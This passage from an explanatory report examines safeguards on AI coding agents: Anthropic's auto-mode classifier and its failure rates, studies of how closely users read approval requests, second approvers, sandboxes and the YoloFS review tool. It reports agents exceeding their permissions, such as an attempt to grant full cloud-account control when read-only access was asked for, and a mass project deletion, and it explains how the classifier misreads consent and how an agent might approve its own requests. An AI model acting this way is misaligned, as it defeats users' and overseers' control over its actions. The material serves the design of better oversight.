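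Auto mode also suspends a user's broadest exemptions, such as a rule that allows any shell command or any Python program, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

The change tightens the limits for users who had exempted all Python programs, but loosens them for users who read every request, because the classifier may allow an action they would have refused. Anthropic concedes that for careful reviewers the change is "arguably a regression".

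The classifier that blocks actions is itself a model, so it can be wrong. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it let through about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR", a request about a proposed code change, as consent to overwrite the shared history. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but after a wrong block the agent can usually just try another way to do the job.

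Anthropic has since added stricter rules that apply whatever the user says. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

In one internal case, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to create a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch. A scoped credential would have been a more reliable safeguard, because the cloud provider would have refused to create the role.

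### How closely people read approval requests

Software can enforce the pause in an approval step, but not the attention of the person who answers.

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). High approval rates don't prove that users are inattentive, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests were bad. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users do refuse things, then, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the design and not because it is dangerous.

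Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

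Anthropic published these figures while arguing for auto mode. The testers worked in a practice environment where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. The low stakes do less to explain the decline within sessions, because they stayed the same throughout, but general tiredness may explain part of it.

Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

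Researchers outside the company have found similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
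| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |

The respondents were volunteers describing their own conduct, so the true level of care is probably lower. The last row suggests that people ration their attention instead of losing it altogether. One interviewee said there was no way to go through all the requests.

Rationing works only if users can recognize dangerous requests. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the request did not give the user enough information. One common form, "python3 setup.py", looks like routine installation but runs whatever the script contains, so a user could read it carefully and still not know what they were approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

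According to the same paper, the "always allow" button reduces requests but silently widens what the agent may do. Asking users to write rules in advance may not help either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action did. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent tried to act, and they then approved most of the overreach.

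### Approval by a second qualified person

The user is often the wrong person to approve a dangerous step alone. They want the work finished and may have already answered 50 requests. Amazon's peer review brings in a colleague, who can consider a single request about a production system without those pressures. The colleague may also know that another service depends on the environment the agent is trying to delete.

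None of these experiments tested a second approver, so the case for one rests mostly on reasoning. Anthropic's testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Two people who each refused at that rate, independently of each other, would together stop about 31%. If the second person knew the system well and refused 80%, the pair would stop about 83%, almost all of it because of the second person. Adding a second approver therefore does little unless that person has the knowledge and time to judge the commands.

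Colleagues don't always seem to look closely at AI-written work. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and others, which found that code changes written partly by AI received fewer recorded comments and reviews than purely human ones, and that teams accepted them faster. TechTarget reports that SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, surveyed 1,100 developers and found that 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before saving it to the project.

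A second person is more likely to catch a harmful request if the company sends them only the few that could do lasting damage, with a description of the effect as well as the command. The company also has to make sure that the agent can't give the approval itself. An agent that runs with its user's permissions might be able to if that user approves other people's requests, so the software should require a login that the agent can't access.

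Requiring a second engineer's approval is slow, and the rule is hardest to keep during an outage at night, when that engineer may be asleep and every minute of delay costs money. Companies often need an emergency exception. People who work alone, as Grigorev does, have nobody to ask for approval.

### What the limits cost

Approving each action uses up much of the time that an agent saves. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". According to Anthropic, teams and businesses that use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but the developers who adopted it may already have been more productive.

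Limits can also stop legitimate work. Sandboxes contributed to the problems in 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed. Some sandboxes prevented programmers from running tests or building software. The agent's program would then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after repeated offers some users turned the sandbox off.

The most serious drawback of these limits is that users can switch them off, and then they protect nobody. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking.

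Anthropic reports that Claude Code users often bypass approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. By June 2026, 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule exempting some commands, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often.

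Deployers can set limits that their staff cannot remove. Anthropic lets administrators fix one permission mode for a whole organisation, and a scoped credential restricts what an agent can do whichever mode the user picks. But these limits have to allow the work staff need to do, or staff will ask for a wider credential, and a tired administrator may grant it.

Another way to reduce the burden of approval is to ask people to review an agent's results instead of its requests. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which holds back an agent's file changes until the user reviews and accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes. YoloFS interrupts the user mid-task only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because that can't be undone later.

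In tests of YoloFS, agents received 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three YoloFS still held the changes back for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents matched the baseline success rate of 99% with fewer interruptions.

The final review still relies on the user, who may accept a long list of changes without reading it. YoloFS also covers only files on the user's own machine, so it could not hold back an email, a refund, or a command like the one PocketOS's agent sent to Railway.
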